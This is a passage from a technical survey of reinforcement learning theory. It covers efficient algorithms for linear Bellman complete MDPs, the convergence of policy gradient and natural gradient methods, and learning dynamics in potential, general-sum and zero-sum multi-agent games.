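These arguments bound the number of samples, but not the time needed to find the most optimistic candidate. Even for linear functions, this search is a nonconvex problem that no known method solves efficiently in general. LSVI-UCB avoids the search by adding a bonus at each state-action pair, but the bonus $\beta\|x\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$ is not linear in $x$. This nonlinearity does no harm in a linear MDP, where the Bellman update of any function is linear. Completeness, however, covers only the updates of linear functions, so the update of an estimate plus its bonus may fall outside the class. A table avoids this problem because it can also represent the bonus.

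Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026), in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, describe how far efficient algorithms have come:

| Algorithm | What it needs besides completeness |
|---|---|
| Zanette and colleagues, 2020 | some policy reaches every feature direction |
| Golowich and Moitra, 2024 | a constant number of actions and bounded Q-function parameters |
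| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | deterministic transitions and an optimiser over all states and actions |
| Mhammedi and colleagues, 2026 | deterministic transitions and an optimiser over the actions in one state |

With finitely many actions, the last requirement can be met by comparing them one by one. Rewards and starting states may be random. The algorithm of Mhammedi and colleagues proceeds step by step through the episode and builds a small set of policies whose feature vectors span those of all other policies, up to a small error and with bounded coefficients. This set serves the same purpose as visiting every state-action pair in a table. The algorithm also estimates the parameters of the immediate rewards first, because the parameters of the Q-functions can grow without bound even under completeness. As of July 2026, it was still unknown whether an efficient algorithm exists for random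 transitions and many actions.

Frozen Policy Iteration makes similar progress when the Q-function of every policy is linear. It too requires deterministic transitions, and its regret over $T$ episodes is $\tilde O(\sqrt{d^2H^6T})$. A recorded return becomes outdated when the policy changes, and without a simulator the agent may never see the same state again. Ke and colleagues therefore use the effective count to decide which data to keep. The algorithm stores only the return that follows the last poorly covered pair in each episode. All later states on that path are well covered, and the algorithm no longer changes the policy there, so the stored return remains valid for every later policy. The offline lower bound of Wang and colleagues holds under the same linearity assumption, but the online problem is tractable because the agent can collect such returns.

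## Policy gradients, for one agent and for several

The methods so far estimate values and derive a policy from them. A policy gradient method instead adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the actual return $J(\theta) = V^{\pi_\theta}(\mu)$, the expected value when the starting state has distribution $\mu$. Unlike TD, it follows the gradient of a fixed objective, so the return can serve as the Lyapunov function.

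### What every smooth parameterisation keeps

Suppose the gradient of the return $J$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$. A gradient step of size $1/L$ then raises $J$ by at least $\|\nabla J\|^2/(2L)$. If $J$ starts at $J_0$ and cannot exceed $J_{\max}$, the smallest squared gradient norm over $T$ steps is at most $2L(J_{\max}-J_0)/T$. The same argument applies to a table and a smooth neural network because it does not require contraction, feature projection or completeness. With unbiased noisy gradients and suitable step sizes, a similar result holds on average.

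But a small gradient need not mean a good policy. Take episodes of one step that start in state A or B with equal probability. The right action pays 1 in A and 3 in B, and the wrong action pays nothing. A single parameter $u$ sets the probability of the right action to $\sigma(u)$ in A and $\sigma(-2u)$ in B, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The return is

$$J(u) = \tfrac12\,[\,\sigma(u) + 3\,\sigma(-2u)\,].$$

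The return has a maximum of about 1.53 near $u = -2$. But if $u$ starts above about 2, gradient ascent increases it forever and the return approaches 0.5. A tabular policy would reach a return of 2, because it can be improved in B without being made worse in A.

### Gradient domination in a table

The tabular proof uses exactly this freedom. Let $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ be the advantage of an action, and let $d^\pi(s)$ be the discounted share of time that $\pi$ spends in $s$. The performance difference lemma of Sham Kakade and John Langford expresses the shortfall of $\pi$ through its own advantages, weighted by the visits $d^*$ of an optimal policy:

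$$V^* - V^\pi = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^*(s)\sum_a \pi^*(a|s)\,A^\pi(s,a).$$

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, turn this into a bound on the gradient. The inner sum is at most $\max_a A^\pi(s,a)$, which is never negative. Replacing $d^*$ with $d^\pi$ then costs at most the factor $M = \max_s d^*(s)/d^\pi(s)$, the distribution mismatch:

$$V^* - V^\pi \le \frac{M}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\pi(s)\max_a A^\pi(s,a) = M\,\max_{\bar\pi}\,\langle\bar\pi-\pi,\,\nabla_\pi J\rangle.$$

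When the parameters are the action probabilities themselves, the last expression is the steepest first-order improvement available. The equality holds because the best $\bar\pi$ can pick the best action in each state separately. If no direction improves $J$ to first order and $M$ is finite, the policy is optimal, even though $J$ is not concave. This property is called gradient domination.

The factor $M$ has the same role here as the requirement of infinitely many visits in Q-learning. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate it with a chain of $H+2$ states, with four actions in each intermediate state, a reward only at the far end and $\gamma = H/(H+1)$. If the policy takes the advancing action with probability below ¼ everywhere, then for $H = 600$ the gradient's norm is below $10^{-71}$, while the policy's value is at least 75 below the optimum. The inequality still holds because $M$ is at least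 of order $4^H$. Other tabular algorithms explore this chain efficiently, so the difficulty is specific to gradient methods. A starting distribution $\mu$ that covers all states removes the difficulty, because $d^\pi(s) \ge (1-\gamma)\mu(s)$.

### The softmax and its slow start

Most implementations use a softmax, which takes actions with probability proportional to $e^{\theta_{s,a}}$. Its gradient has an extra factor:

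$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_{s,a}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d^\pi(s)\,\pi(a|s)\,A^\pi(s,a).$$

An action with a large advantage contributes almost nothing to the gradient if the policy rarely takes it. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless prove that gradient ascent on a tabular softmax policy converges to the optimum if the steps are small enough and the starting distribution $\mu$ is positive in every state, but they give no rate of convergence.

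In 2020 Jincheng Mei, Chenjun Xiao, Csaba Szepesvári and Dale Schuurmans proved a convergence rate of order $1/t$. With one state, the derivative of $J$ with respect to the best action's parameter is $\pi(a^*)\Delta$, where $a^*$ is the best action and $\Delta$ is the gap between $J$ and its optimal value. The gradient is therefore at least this large, $\|\nabla J\| \ge \pi(a^*)\Delta$. Let $c$ be the smallest probability of $a^*$ along the gradient flow. Then $\dot\Delta = -\|\nabla J\|^2 \le -c^2\Delta^2$, and integrating gives $\Delta \le 1/(c^2t)$. This bound requires $c$ to be positive, which is harder to prove.

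The constant affects how long learning takes. With two actions whose rewards are 1 and 0, a policy that starts with probability 0.001 on the better action takes about 506 units of flow time to raise that probability to ½. From 0.0001 it takes about 5,000.

### Natural gradients

The natural policy gradient multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, the average of $gg^\top$ with $g(s,a) = \nabla_\theta\log\pi(a|s)$. For a tabular softmax this cancels both $d^\pi(s)$ and $\pi(a|s)$, and the update becomes

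$$\pi_{t+1}(a|s) \propto \pi_t(a|s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}A^{\pi_t}(s,a)\Big).$$

In the two-action example, the flow now takes 6.9 units of time instead of 506.

To prove convergence, one solves this formula for the advantage and puts it into the performance difference lemma. With $Z_t(s)$ for the normalising constant and KL for the relative entropy,

$$V^* - V^{\pi_t} = \frac1\eta\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^*}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1}) + \log Z_t(s)\big].$$

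The relative entropies cancel when summed over $t$, and the policy's improvement at each step bounds the remaining term. For rewards between 0 and 1, Agarwal and colleagues obtain an error of at most $\varepsilon$ after $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ steps, regardless of the number of states or the mismatch. For ten states, two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, that is 200 steps. Their bound for plain gradient ascent on the probabilities is over a billion steps, even with perfect coverage. Both counts assume exact gradients, so they exclude the work of estimating advantages at states the agent rarely visits.

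### Compatible features and biased critics

With a log-linear policy, $\pi(a|s) \propto e^{\theta^\top x(s,a)}$, the vector $g(s,a)$ is the feature vector minus its average over the policy's actions. The natural gradient direction, up to a constant, is the solution $w$ of a regression under the policy's own data:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb E\big[(A^\pi(s,a) - w^\top g(s,a))^2\big].$$

The components of $g$ are called compatible features. Richard Sutton and colleagues showed in 1999 that a critic, meaning a learned value estimate that supplies the advantages, can be wrong at every state-action pair and still give the exact policy gradient if it is fitted with these features. At the minimum the residual is orthogonal to every component of $g$, so $\mathbb E[g\,A^\pi] = \mathbb E[g\,(w^\top g)]$. The left side is the true policy gradient, apart from the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the right side uses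 the critic's estimates in place of the true advantages.

This guarantee does not extend to other critics. Suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 0, and the critic has a single feature, with values 1 and 2 for those actions. If the policy takes both equally often, the least-squares weight is 0.2 and the estimates are 0.2 and 0.4. The critic rates the worse action higher, so the estimated gradient has the wrong sign. The weight stays positive for every policy that takes the first action at all, so the policy converges to the worse action. An actor-critic method, which trains the policy and critic together, then settles where the estimated gradient is zero rather than where the true gradient is zero.

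Compatible features also need refitting whenever the policy changes. The gradient is exact for the least-squares fit, but a TD critic converges to the projected Bellman solution, which is generally different.

### The price of approximation in the natural gradient bound

Agarwal and colleagues analyse a variant that regresses $Q^\pi$ on the original features. Let $B$ bound the length of the features and $W$ the length of the regression weights. For $k$ actions, the best of the first $T$ policies falls short of any chosen comparison policy by at most

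$$\frac{BW}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log k}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{4k\,\kappa\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}}{(1-\gamma)^3}} + \frac{\sqrt{4k\,\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}}{1-\gamma}$$

in expectation. More samples reduce $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$, the excess error of the regression. The factor $\kappa$ compares the feature covariance along the comparison policy's path with that of the starting distribution, and a well-chosen starting distribution keeps it of the order of the number of features. The last term is the additional price of function approximation. It contains the mean squared error of the best fit at the states the comparison policy visits, with actions drawn uniformly. It is zero for a table, and also in a linear MDP, where every policy has a linear Q-function.

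With two actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 makes the last term 2.8, while no policy can be worth more than 10. If the error is known only on the agent's own data, the term becomes $8.9\sqrt{M'}$, where $M' \ge 1$ is the largest ratio between the comparison weights and the starting distribution. For $M' = 2$ the term is about 12.6, which is more than any policy can be worth, so the bound guarantees nothing.

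Plain gradients have an analogous condition. Let $C(s,a)$ be the ratio of the optimal policy's visits to a pair to the current policy's visits, minus the same ratio for the state alone. The performance difference lemma then gives, for any vector $v$,

$$V^* - V^\pi = v^\top\nabla J + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[(C - v^\top g)\,A^\pi\big].$$

At a stationary point the first term is zero, so the policy is optimal if some combination of the compatible features equals $C$. For a tabular softmax, such a combination always exists while all the probabilities are positive. With shared parameters, we have to assume that it exists, and a version of this assumption appears below for networks of agents.

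### Ordering decides, not the size of the error

An upper bound with an approximation term does not show that the error actually causes failure. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, a paper first presented in 2023, examine the simplest case: one state, exact gradients and a log-linear policy. Four actions pay 9, 8, 7 and 6. The same four feature vectors, $(0,-2)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(2,0)$, are assigned to the actions in three different ways:

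| Features of the actions paying 9, 8, 7, 6 | Distance from rewards to best linear fit | Best linear fit | Softmax gradient reaches | Natural gradient reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,-2),(-1,0),(0,1),(2,0)$ | 14.2 | 4.4, −0.8, −2.2, 1.6 | 9 | 9 |
| $(0,-2),(0,1),(-1,0),(2,0)$ | 14.3 | 4, −2, −1, 2 | 8 | 9 |
| $(-1,0),(0,-2),(0,1),(2,0)$ | 14.6 | −0.6, 3.6, −1.8, 1.2 | 9 | 8 |

The approximation errors are nearly equal, and larger than any possible loss of reward, yet the outcomes differ.

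In this setting, each natural gradient step adds the same multiple of the rewards' best linear fit to the scores $\theta^\top x_a$, so the policy converges to the action with the highest fitted reward. Mei and colleagues prove that the method converges to the optimum from every starting point if and only if the best action has the strictly highest fitted reward. Convergence is then exponentially fast.

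The plain softmax gradient depends on the whole ranking. In the second row, let $\theta = (0,t)$ with $t$ large, so that the policy mostly takes the action paying 8. The actions paying 7 and 6 each have a probability of about $e^{-t}$, while the best action has a probability of only about $e^{-3t}$. The gradient therefore comes almost entirely from moving away from the two worse actions, which raises $t$ and makes the best action even less likely. In the first row, the best action is as likely as the one paying 7 at the corresponding point, and following the gradient leads to the best action.

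Two conditions together guarantee success from any start. Some linear function of the features must rank the actions in the same order as their rewards, and each feature vector must satisfy $x_i^\top x_i > x_i^\top x_j$ for every other action $j$, which means that $\theta = x_i$ makes action $i$ the most likely. The proof follows the parameter along the ranking direction $w$. With $r' = Xw$, the gradient flow gives

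$$\frac{d}{dt}\,w^\top\theta = \mathrm{Cov}_\pi(r',r) = \tfrac12\sum_{a,b}\pi(a)\pi(b)\,[r'(a)-r'(b)]\,[r(a)-r(b)] \ge 0,$$

because both brackets have the same sign. The parameter never loses ground in that direction, and the rest of the proof shows that it cannot settle on an inferior action. A table satisfies both conditions.

Realizability alone is not enough for policy gradients either. Suppose three actions with features $(0,-2)$, $(-10,4)$ and $(0,1)$ have rewards 4, 2 and −2, which are exactly linear in the features with weights $w = (-1,-2)$. Starting from $\theta = (-\ln2,\ln2)$, the policy takes the second action more than 99.98% of the time. The third action is eight times as likely as the first, which is the best, so the gradient mainly reduces the third action's probability, and the policy never shifts to the best action. The third feature vector violates the condition on inner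 products. The natural gradient solves this problem because the linear fit is exact.

The ordering condition is sufficient but not necessary, as Mei and colleagues show with a six-action example. Even when the softmax gradient succeeds, it can be very slow. In the first row of the table, the runs took 8.5 million steps with the softmax gradient and 85 with the natural gradient. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) also studies bandits and requires features that can reproduce the ordering of the rewards. Mei and colleagues leave the question open for problems with several states, where an ordering of rewards would not suffice because the advantages change with the policy.

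### Several agents with a common potential

When several agents each follow the gradient of their own return, the guarantee of a stationary point survives if one function rises for all of them. A Markov potential game has such a function. Whenever player $i$ alone changes policy,

$$V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) = \Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}).$$

Differentiating shows that each player's own gradient equals the corresponding block of $\nabla\Phi$. Independent learning is therefore gradient ascent on $\Phi$, even though no player knows $\Phi$, so the single-agent argument applies without change. Games in which all players receive the same reward are a special case.

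In the tabular case, gradient domination also holds for each player separately. When the other players' policies are fixed, each player faces a single-agent decision process, so a player who cannot improve by following the gradient is already playing a best response. With adequate coverage, every stationary point is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Stefanos Leonardos and colleagues, and independently Runyu Zhang, Zhaolin Ren and Na Li, used this in 2021 to prove convergence rates for tabular potential games.

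The equilibrium can be a poor one. In a game where two players each receive 1 if both choose the first action, 10 if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise, a player gains from moving towards the first action whenever the other chooses it with probability above 10/11. If both start by choosing it with probability 0.95, they converge to always choosing it and receive 1 each. The joint policy is a product of separate policies, so it cannot shift probability directly from one joint action to another, and convergence to a global optimum is no longer guaranteed, even with tables.

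*Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives a method whose bound on the number of steps does not explicitly depend on the number of states. Each player drops the factor $d^\pi(s)$ from its gradient. This factor weights each state by how often the policy visits it, which slows learning in rarely visited states. With exact gradients, the method finds an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own policy, in $O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ steps.

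They also give a version with linear function approximation that learns from samples, for state spaces that may be infinite. It needs $O(1/\varepsilon^5)$ samples, so halving the error takes 32 times as many. Each player estimates a Q-function averaged over the other players' actions, using features of only the state and the player's own action, so the features don't have to cover the joint actions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of players. As in the single-agent bound, if the features cannot represent the averaged Q-function, an error remains no matter how much data is used. The guarantee bounds the gain from deviating, averaged over all rounds, so some joint policy along the way is close to equilibrium, but the last one may not be.

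### When the joint update is not a gradient

In a general game, player $i$ minimises a cost $f_i$ over parameters $x_i$. The joint update follows $-\omega$, where $\omega$ stacks the gradients $\partial f_i/\partial x_i$. If the costs are smooth, $\omega$ is the gradient of a single function only if its matrix of derivatives $D\omega$ is symmetric. For two players, this requires $\partial^2f_1/\partial x_1\partial x_2 = \partial^2f_2/\partial x_1\partial x_2$, which need not hold when their costs differ.

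A small example shows the consequence. Let

$$f_1 = \tfrac12x^2 + xy, \qquad f_2 = \tfrac12y^2 + 4xy, \qquad D\omega = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\4&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

At the origin, each player minimizes its own cost given the other's choice, so the origin is a Nash equilibrium. But $D\omega$ has eigenvalues 3 and −1, so the joint flow from $(0.01,-0.02)$ moves away from the equilibrium as $e^t$. The flow converges to the origin only from starting points on a single line.

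Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, find the same behaviour in a standard control problem. The dynamics are linear, each player's control is a linear function of the state, and the costs are quadratic. With a single agent, policy gradient converges to the optimum in this problem, again because of gradient domination. This property also makes every stationary point of the joint update a Nash equilibrium, provided the starting states vary in all directions. Linear policies can represent the equilibrium exactly, and the gradients are exact, so approximation error cannot explain the behaviour.

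Mazumdar and colleagues prove that if $D\omega$ at an equilibrium has eigenvalues with both positive and negative real parts, and none with real part zero, gradient play with small steps avoids that equilibrium from almost every nearby start. To see how common such equilibria are, they drew 1,000 random transition matrices for each setting of the costs and controls, in games where two players each have two parameters. Depending on the setting, between 0 and 25% of the games had such an equilibrium. We can infer little from this one family of small games about the frequency elsewhere, but random search found hundreds of cases, so these equilibria are not a rare accident.

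In one of the simulated games, the eigenvalues are 10.88, 2.02, −0.21 and −0.06. With a step size of 0.05, a small deviation in the most unstable direction doubles about every 66 steps. Runs that started within 0.25 of the equilibrium ended in a cycle around it, and the time average of the parameters did not converge to the equilibrium either. Smaller steps do not remove the cycle because it belongs to the mean flow, which unbiased sampling noise does not change.

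This kind of instability cannot occur in zero-sum games. When $f_2 = -f_1$, the mixed derivatives in $v^\top D\omega\,v$ cancel, leaving only the curvature of each player's cost in its own parameters, which is never negative at an equilibrium. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) proves global convergence for zero-sum linear-quadratic games when the players move in turn and the leader uses a natural gradient.

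### Cooperative networks of agents

Agents with private rewards can restore a common objective by agreeing to maximise the average reward. The difficulty is that no agent observes this average. Kaiqing Zhang and colleagues proposed a solution in 2018, in which each agent trains its own linear critic and repeatedly averages its parameters with those of its neighbours in a communication network:

$$W_i \leftarrow \sum_j a_{ij}W_j - \eta\,g_i(W_i),$$

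where $g_i$ is the negative of the TD update with agent $i$'s own reward. If the weights $a_{ij}$ sum to one over both rows and columns, the mixing leaves the mean $\bar W$ of all critics unchanged. A linear TD update is also linear in the parameters and the reward together, so the mean of the $g_i$ is exactly the update of a single critic at $\bar W$ that observes the average reward. Communication meanwhile shrinks the disagreement between agents. The critic step thus reduces to on-policy TD for one agent, and each agent improves its own policy with its own copy of the critic.

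The cancellation is no longer exact for neural critics. Dai, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Neural Policy Gradient Algorithm for Global Convergence*, recover it approximately with very wide, nearly linear networks and ball projection around the initial weights. Every agent observes the global state and all actions, and only the rewards are private. The analysis further assumes:

- the communication links connect all agents within every time window of some fixed length, with weights that sum to one in both directions and stay above a positive minimum;
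- rewards are bounded;
- the network inputs do not cluster around any hyperplane through the origin;
- the gradient of the return is Lipschitz, and the variance of its estimates is bounded;
- the policy's discounted visits and its stationary distribution do not differ too much;
- an infinitely wide network of bounded complexity can represent the Q-function of every policy that occurs in training.

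Dai and colleagues use these assumptions to prove convergence to a stationary point. To prove global optimality, they also assume that the infinitely wide network can represent the difference of visit ratios $C(s,a)$ defined above, up to a term involving the current parameters. This assumption replaces the freedom to change the policy separately in each state. It is hard to check because $C$ depends on the unknown optimal policy.

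The proof also has a problem with how it scales the networks. With $N$ agents and $m$ neurons for each, the output is multiplied by $(mN)^{-p}$ with $p > ½$, whereas the proof for neural TD uses $p = ½$. By the paper's bounds, the mean squared output of any critic in the ball of radius $B$ is at most $2(1+B^2)(mN)^{1-2p}$, which tends to zero as the networks widen. The scores that determine the policy also vanish, so every policy the networks can represent approaches uniformly random action. Finite networks therefore do not approach the infinitely wide class that the theorem relies on, and convergence to the optimum does not follow. Setting $p = ½$ would restore the range of outputs, but the paper's error terms would then no longer shrink with width.

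Dai and colleagues also tested the algorithm on six robots that had to reach a destination with few collisions. Its return was close to that of a centralised method with exact gradients, and it took less computing time. The simulations show that the algorithm can work on small maps, but they used networks of finite width, so they are not evidence for the wide-network limit in the theorem.

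## Two-player zero-sum games

Two-player zero-sum games have a Bellman operator that is a contraction, so this part of the tabular theory carries over to them. They cannot have a function that rises for all the agents, as potential games do, because one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.

### The minimax operator and minimax Q-learning

Start with a single state. The first player picks a row $a$ of a payoff matrix $X$, the second picks a column $b$, and the second pays the first $X(a,b)$. Both may randomise, with probabilities $\mu$ and $\nu$. The value of the game is

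$$\mathrm{val}(X) = \max_\mu\min_\nu\,\mu^\top X\nu = \min_\nu\max_\mu\,\mu^\top X\nu,$$

where the second equality is John von Neumann's minimax theorem.

Suppose no entry of $X$ differs from the same entry of $Y$ by more than $e$. For any $\mu$ and $\nu$, the number $\mu^\top X\nu$ is a weighted average of entries, so $\mu^\top X\nu \le \mu^\top Y\nu + e$. Taking the minimum over $\nu$ and then the maximum over $\mu$ on both sides preserves the inequality, which gives $\mathrm{val}(X) \le \mathrm{val}(Y) + e$. Exchanging $X$ and $Y$ gives the other direction:

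$$|\mathrm{val}(X) - \mathrm{val}(Y)| \le \max_{a,b}|X(a,b) - Y(a,b)|.$$

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley used this fact for games with many states. Shapley's operator replaces the maximum in the Bellman operator with the value of a matrix game:

$$(BV)(s) = \mathrm{val}\big(r(s,\cdot,\cdot) + \gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\,|\,s,\cdot,\cdot]\big).$$

If $V$ changes by at most $e$, every entry of the matrix changes by at most $\gamma e$, and so does the value of the matrix game. $B$ is therefore a contraction in the maximum norm and has a unique fixed point $V^*$. Suppose the first player uses an optimal strategy for the matrix game at $V^*$ in every state. Against any opponent, the expected reward from one step plus the discounted $V^*$ of the next state is at least $V^*$ of the current state. Repeating the argument shows that the first player's expected discounted return is at least $V^*$. The second player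 can likewise ensure that this return is at most $V^*$, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

Minimax Q-learning, which Michael Littman introduced in 1994, stores an entry for every state and joint action:

$$Q(s,a,b) \leftarrow Q(s,a,b) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\,\mathrm{val}(Q(s',\cdot,\cdot)) - Q(s,a,b)\,\big].$$

The tabular convergence proof carries over line by line to two-player zero-sum games. The value of a matrix game lies between the matrix's smallest and largest entries, so the boundedness proof still works, and the shrinking-boxes argument uses only the contraction property. The agent must visit every joint action in every state infinitely often, observe the opponent's actions, and solve a small linear programme at each update.

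The policy that minimax value iteration learns does not depend on how the opponent plays. In rock-paper-scissors, it stays uniform even against someone who always plays rock. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore do not count the method as rational in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, where a rational method is one that converges to a best response when the opponent's policy converges.

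### The norm mismatch gets worse

A game in which the second player has only one action is an ordinary decision process, so every single-agent counterexample, including the two-state chain, is also a counterexample for linear minimax Q-learning. Giving the second player more actions makes the mismatch of norms larger. The value at a successor state can change by as much as the largest change over joint actions, so in the weighted norm the operator multiplies distances by up to $\gamma/\sqrt{b_{\min}}$, where $b_{\min}$ is the smallest probability of a joint action. If each player has two equally likely actions, $b_{\min}$ is ¼ and the factor is below one only for $\gamma < 0.5$, compared with a limit of 0.71 for a single agent with two actions. If each player has ten equally likely actions, the limit is 0.1.

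A game with one state attains this bound. Take the table

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

whose value is 0, because the first player chooses the top row and the second the left column. Raising the top-left entry to 0.5 raises the value to 0.5. The two tables are 0.25 apart in the weighted norm, and their updates are $0.5\gamma$ apart, twice $\gamma$ times the original distance.

Lee and Lim's joint spectral radius test does extend to games. If $\mu_X,\nu_X$ and $\mu_Y,\nu_Y$ are optimal strategies for the two matrices, then

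$$\mu_Y^\top(X-Y)\,\nu_X \le \mathrm{val}(X)-\mathrm{val}(Y) \le \mu_X^\top(X-Y)\,\nu_Y.$$

The difference is thus again a weighted average of differences between entries, and linear minimax Q-learning is again a linear system that switches between matrices. There is one matrix for each deterministic joint policy, so 100 states and two actions per player give $4^{100}$ matrices.

### When each player learns alone

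Independent learners see only the state, their own action and their own payoff, so player $i$ can estimate only a local Q-function $q_i(s,a_i)$, which averages over the opponent's actions. The table is smaller, but its update target changes with the opponent's policy, so no fixed operator describes the updates.

In matching pennies, the first player wins 1 if two coins show the same side and loses 1 otherwise. Suppose the players show heads with probabilities $½+x$ and $½+y$. The first player's expected payoff is then $4xy$, and if both players follow their gradients, $\dot x = 4y$ and $\dot y = -4x$. The path circles the equilibrium forever. As shown in the previous section, a zero-sum game has no unstable direction at an equilibrium, and a matrix game has no stable direction either. With steps of size $\eta$, the path spirals outwards because each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium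 by $\sqrt{1+16\eta^2}$.

The tabular solution of Chen and colleagues builds on smoothed best responses. In a matrix game, each player keeps a policy $\pi_i$ and a table $q_i$. The table moves towards the observed payoff of the action just played, with step $\alpha$. The policy moves towards the softmax of the table with temperature $\tau$:

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \pi_i + \beta\,[\,\sigma_\tau(q_i) - \pi_i\,], \qquad \sigma_\tau(q)(a) \propto e^{q(a)/\tau}.$$

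The step $\beta$ is a small fixed fraction of $\alpha$, so the opponent's policy looks almost constant to the table.

Suppose the tables are exact. Write $X_i$ for player $i$'s payoff matrix, $\pi_{-i}$ for the opponent's policy, $b_i = \sigma_\tau(X_i\pi_{-i})$ for the smoothed best response and $\mathcal H$ for entropy. The Lyapunov function is the regularised Nash gap

$$G_\tau = \sum_i\Big[\max_\mu\big\{\mu^\top X_i\pi_{-i} + \tau\mathcal H(\mu)\big\} - \pi_i^\top X_i\pi_{-i} - \tau\mathcal H(\pi_i)\Big].$$

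Along the flow $\dot\pi_i = b_i - \pi_i$, the maximum changes at the rate $b_i^\top X_i(b_{-i}-\pi_{-i})$, because $b_i$ attains it. Summed over both players, the terms $b_i^\top X_ib_{-i}$ cancel, since one player's gain is the other's loss. The terms $\pi_i^\top X_i\pi_{-i}$ cancel at all times for the same reason. Entropy is concave, so $-\tau\mathcal H(\pi_i)$ grows at most at the rate $\tau\mathcal H(\pi_i) - \tau\mathcal H(b_i)$. Adding everything up gives

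$$\dot G_\tau \le -G_\tau.$$

In matching pennies, the flow near the equilibrium becomes $\dot x = y/\tau - x$ and $\dot y = -x/\tau - y$. Trajectories still rotate, but their distance from the equilibrium now shrinks as $e^{-t}$.

The limit is an equilibrium of the game with the entropy terms added, and its Nash gap in the original game can be as large as $2\tau\log m$ for $m$ actions. With two actions and $\tau = 0.1$, that is about 0.14.

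### From one state to many

For Markov games, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues runs this procedure in an inner loop while holding the next state's value $v_i(s')$ fixed, and then sets $v_i(s) = \pi_i(s)^\top q_i(s)$. This outer step approximates Shapley's operator. If rewards are at most 1, all table entries stay within $1/(1-\gamma)$, so no projection is necessary.

Each player keeps its own $v_i$, and $v_1 + v_2$ is generally not zero, so the inner games are not exactly zero-sum and the cancellations above leave a remainder. The proof treats $\|v_1+v_2\|_\infty$ as an additional Lyapunov function, which shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ in each outer round, up to the error in the tables.

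Within the inner loop, the policy gap $P$ and the squared table error $E$ can each increase the other. Up to smaller terms, $P$ changes per step by at most $-c\beta P + C\beta E$, and $E$ by at most $-c\alpha E + C\beta P$. The sum $P + \kappa E$ shrinks if $\kappa$ is small enough and the step-size ratio $\beta/\alpha$ is below a constant that depends on $\kappa$, so the ratio need not tend to zero. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ on top of a smoothing bias of order $\tau\log m/(1-\gamma)^2$ then takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors.

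That rate conceals a large constant. An extended version of the analysis, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, traces it to exploration. In a matrix game with payoffs of at most 1, the softmax guarantees each action only the probability

$$\ell_\tau = \frac{1}{1+(m-1)e^{2/\tau}},$$

and $\beta/\alpha$ must be below $\tau\ell_\tau^3/32$. With two actions and $\tau = 0.1$, this is about $3\times10^{-29}$. Reducing the bias means lowering $\tau$, so the number of samples needed for a true Nash gap of $\varepsilon$ is exponential in $1/\varepsilon$. The remedy is to mix a share $\tau$ of uniform exploration into the softmax. The requirement then falls to order $\varepsilon^{-8}$, up to logarithms, for matrix games and Markov games alike.

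### Two timescales with linear features

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Timescale Q-Learning with Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, carry the method over to parameters. Player $i$ has features $x_i(s,a_i)$ of the state and its own action, and keeps four parameter vectors:

| Parameters | Use | Update |
|---|---|---|
| $w_i$ | estimate the local Q-function | every step, with step size $\alpha$ |
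| $\theta_i$ | determine the policy $\pi_{\theta_i}$, a softmax of $x_i^\top\theta_i$ | every step, with a much smaller $\beta$ |
| $\bar w_i$ and $\bar\theta_i$ | evaluate the next state | copied from $w_i$ and $\theta_i$ every $K$ steps |

At each step the player sets

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \beta\,(w_i - \theta_i),$$

acts according to $\pi_{\theta_i}$, and then updates

$$w_i \leftarrow \Gamma_M\Big(w_i + \alpha\,x_i(s,a_i)\,\big[\,r_i + \gamma\,v_i(s') - x_i(s,a_i)^\top w_i\,\big]\Big),$$

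where

$$v_i(s') = \sum_a\pi_{\bar\theta_i}(a|s')\;\mathrm{clip}\big(x_i(s',a)^\top\bar w_i\big).$$

The section on imposed bounds introduced the devices used here. The frozen copies turn the fast update into a regression, clipping at $\pm1/(1-\gamma)$ keeps the targets within the bounds of the tabular case, and $\Gamma_M$ projects onto the ball of radius $M$. The slow parameters don't need a separate projection because they are weighted averages of points in the ball.

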